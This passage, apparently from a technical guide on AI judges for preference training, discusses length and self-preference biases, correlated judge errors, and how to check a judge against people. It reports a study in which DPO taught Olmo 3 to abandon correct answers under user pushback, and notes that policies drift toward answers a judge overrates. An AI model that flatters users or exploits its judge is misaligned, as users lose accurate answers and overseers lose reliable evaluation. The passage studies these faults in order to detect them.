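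Judging each pair in both orders doesn't cancel a preference for length, because swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, reports that both people and GPT-4o tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate. When the difference was very large, people tended to choose the shorter one. Ai2 found a length bias in Olmo 3's unfiltered preference data, where the two answers differed by more than 538 tokens in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs. Ai2 capped the difference at 100 tokens.

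AI judges may also prefer their own answers, those of models from the same family, or those of models that behave similarly, as they did in studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). If the policy and judge come from the same family, the policy may already tend to make the mistakes that the judge misses, and training will reinforce them.

Using several AI judges helps less than using several human ones. Yang and colleagues found that panels of different models did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that specialised scoring models and general language models also tend to make the same errors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that combining judges or reversing the order of answers does not reduce a bias that all the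 judges share. Combining reward models in an ensemble does not correct their shared errors either.

AI-generated data can pass on faults that no example contains. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that after DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 abandoned correct answers 32% of the time when a user objected, up from 12% before. Almost none of the 260,000 training pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those that did contained the fault.

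Most of the increase came from the half of the data made without a judge. The large Qwen model that wrote the preferred answers gave way to users 22.5 times as often as the small one that wrote the rejected answers, and Olmo learned this difference through DPO. When the researchers reversed the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. The GPT-judged data had less than half as much effect, perhaps because its preferred answers came from many models. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs did little to lower the rate, so a developer has to test the trained model for such faults rather than rely on inspecting the data.

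### Checking the judge

An AI judge's agreement with people has to be compared with the highest agreement it could reach. If labellers agree with one another 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, and each is right about 84% of the time, even a perfect judge would agree with any one of them only about 84% of the time.

Measuring how often an AI judge agrees with people is affordable. If the true agreement rate is about 75%, 50 comparisons measure it to within 12 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 800 comparisons, which cost $1,040 at $1.30 each, measure it to within 3 points. A developer should also calculate the rate separately for pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of the first group and 60% of the second averages 75% if the groups are the same size, but it favours longer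 answers, so a policy trained on its labels will learn to write at length.

In Hakimi and colleagues' project, AI labels were better value for training, but people were still essential for testing. A classifier trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28, beat one trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. This result depended on asking GPT-5.2 the same two simple questions that people had answered, instead of one general question. More than half of the human judgements went into the 1,200-comment test set, because several people had to label each comment.

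As with a reward model or a rubric, people need to check the judge after each round of training, not only at the start, because training moves the policy towards answers that the judge overrates. To do this, they compare some of the new answers themselves, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
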